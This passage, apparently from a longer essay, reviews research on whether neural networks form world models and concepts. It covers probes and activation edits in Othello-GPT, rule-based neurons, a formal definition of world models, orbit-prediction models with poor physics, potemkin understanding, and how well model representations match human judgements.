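(Nanda and colleagues report about 35% for a random network, but always guessing "empty" would do better than that, so the earlier baselines are more useful.)

The colour of a disc depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't combine the two, just as it couldn't combine colour and shape in the example of red and blue squares and circles. Someone who tried only a linear probe for black and white would have found a score six points above a random network's, and might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board.

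Both teams also edited the internal board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a direction to the activations x at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the strength. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move and each missing legal move as an error. Changing the colour of a disc reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Li and colleagues used a more complicated edit and got similar results, even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model was therefore applying the rules to positions unlike any in its training.

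In one network, researchers have measured a high concept score, shown that the network uses what the score detects, and shown that it performs well. Beckmann and Queloz cite this network as an example of their second tier of understanding, in which a model tracks a changing situation. But the performance is on the task the network learned, naming legal moves.

### One model of the board or many local rules

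Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the full set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the full board. This should not happen if the network always works out the board first and then the legal moves. Late in the game, most squares are occupied and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

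Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules in single neurons. They cite a neuron from earlier work whose rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent". The rule is only a good guess, because the move at A4 might have captured discs along a different line. The network would need other neurons to correct such mistakes.

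For each neuron, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square, an opponent's disc and one of the player's own discs, in that order along a diagonal.

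They then silenced the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe, but other mechanisms must also contribute, because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions where the silenced pattern made it legal.

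A collection of local rules can be an adequate substitute for understanding. A person checking whether a move is legal also looks along one line at a time. With only eight layers, the network can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one by one, so running many checks in parallel may be the best it can do. But a general procedure for flipping discs would work in every position, whereas the overlapping guesses of local rules could fail in rare ones.

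Two other results show how widely the board representation occurs. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer version of the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and compared their representations using tools developed for matching words across languages. It argues that this comparison is more direct evidence for a learned board than probes are. However, several models could share a representation of the board without being able to use it for anything except predicting moves.

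### What counts as a world model

Three of the researchers behind the original Othello study later proposed a definition of the "world model" it was supposed to have found. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with a read-out condition:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In Othello, w is the game, α(w) is the list of moves the network receives, f₁ is the part of the network before the probe, g is the probe, and φ(w) is the board. The condition is that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for a simple g, for instance a linear one. A good probe score shows that this condition roughly holds, but the full definition includes others to exclude trivial cases.

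A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. For example, counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough information about where places are, so a probe that finds latitudes in a language model may be detecting information that was already in the data. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could extract it from the output. A probe for "car" near the end of a car classifier fails this condition because identifying cars is the classifier's task. The Othello board comes closer to meeting it, since different boards can have the same legal moves and so can't always be recovered from them.

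The model must also be *causal*, which means that at least some aspect of the output depends on it. If z is the network's activations, f₂ is the rest of the network and h picks out an aspect of the output, then some function φ₂ must satisfy

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The edits to Othello-GPT are good evidence for this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect a general-purpose language model to have at most a *local* world model, one that applies only to some inputs.

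These conditions are stricter than requiring a good probe score, but none of them requires the network to apply its world model to a new task. The definition doesn't require good performance either, because it is meant to describe how a system works. A program could play perfect noughts and crosses from a table of moves without having a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would prefer to avoid asking whether networks "understand", because they think the question causes confusion. That is reasonable for a definition, but it leaves the question of competence open.

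### Good orbits, bad physics

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, directly tested a network on new tasks. They first trained a language-model-style network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. It learned to predict where planets would go next, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

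Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, using ellipses. Newton's law explained why the ellipses occur and applied to other problems too:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between the two bodies, and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law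 every time.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the comparison model received the masses directly. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so a list of positions may contain very little information about that mass, which the force depends on. But this wouldn't explain why distance is missing from the formulas, since it can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can make near-perfect predictions with poor physics. They did not probe the network's activations, so their experiment can't show that a high concept score came with poor physics. A probe might well have found some of the physics, as the energy probe in *The Objective Decides* did.

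They also trained five kinds of network on Othello. They then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small sample of these labels, and checked how they labelled other games. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not systematically give matching labels to games that reach different ones. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

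Learning to predict moves had therefore not helped the transformer use the board in a new task. One reason seems to be that the networks grouped together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, the boards it drew often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves.

This result is compatible with a probe that is right on 99.6% of squares. If errors on different squares were independent, such a probe would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). Even if the probe recovered the board perfectly, the board would be only part of what the activations contain, and a network learning a new task from a few examples might rely on something else. Vafa and colleagues also used different networks, which chose a legal move about 90% of the time, far less often than Othello-GPT, and might have had lower probe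 scores too. Probing those same networks would show whether a good board score predicts better use of the board.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues asked a similar question about language models and concepts such as "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy". They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. If a model answers them all correctly without understanding the concept, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

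The main keystone was a definition. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. One of the models, GPT-4o, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. The models also had to classify and edit examples. After defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at writing examples and equally often at editing them. The published failure rate for classification is 55%, on a scale where guessing counts as 100%. Guessing gets half the answers wrong, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time.

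One objection is that giving a correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications, but models that passed them did only modestly better on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than testing people would provide. Many economics students could probably define Pareto optimality and still get a complicated example wrong.

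Their formal definition also poses a difficulty, because a model understands a concept under it only if the model judges every relevant case correctly. A single slip then counts as misunderstanding, and few people would meet that standard. Separating slips from misunderstandings would require checking whether the same model repeats the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested consistency by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge what they had written. On a scale where random answers score 1, inconsistency averaged 0.22 but ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, yet it had one of the highest failure rates at editing examples, so a model can be consistent and still often wrong. They conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but they examined only the models' answers. A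 single representation could also lead to different answers if the model used it in one task but not in another.

### Easy questions asked more than once

Current models are much more reliable than these, but they still make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best model scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

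Occasional slips could account for a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The questions were also chosen to be hard for AI, since each group started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A model that miscounts steaming mugs may have a good concept of steam but fail to see it in the picture. The exam is therefore better evidence about reliability than about concepts. Because models don't have to define the concepts first, it also can't show how far the failures Mancoridis and colleagues found have disappeared. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure representations either, so their results can't show whether models with better concept scores are more consistent.

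### Representations and human judgements

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined both representations and behaviour. They gave language models descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word. LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 89.5% of the time with 24.

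Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying. When the prompt contained only the same description paired with a made-up label, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

The activations produced by each description served as the model's representation of the concept. Xu and colleagues used these to predict human judgements:

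| Human judgement | LLaMA3-70B | FastText, an older word model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two concepts (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Category of an object (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time, and disagreement among people limits the best possible score to about 68%. The model scored a little over halfway between the two. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. The representations also predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. This is a much closer match than Shani and colleagues found for typicality, perhaps because a description and some examples specify a concept better than a single word does.

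Like the Othello work, this study measured both a model's match with human concepts and its competence. But we can't tell from one model with high scores on both that either predicts the other. Xu and colleagues instead compared more than 60 open models. Models whose pattern of similarities between concepts was closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

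This comes closest to the direct test, but it measures similarity to a strong model, not to human labels. Larger models trained on more data tended to be more similar to LLaMA3-70B, and such models usually perform better anyway. Comparing models of similar size and training, and scoring them against human judgements, would better test whether the match itself predicts competence. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when generating ordinary text.
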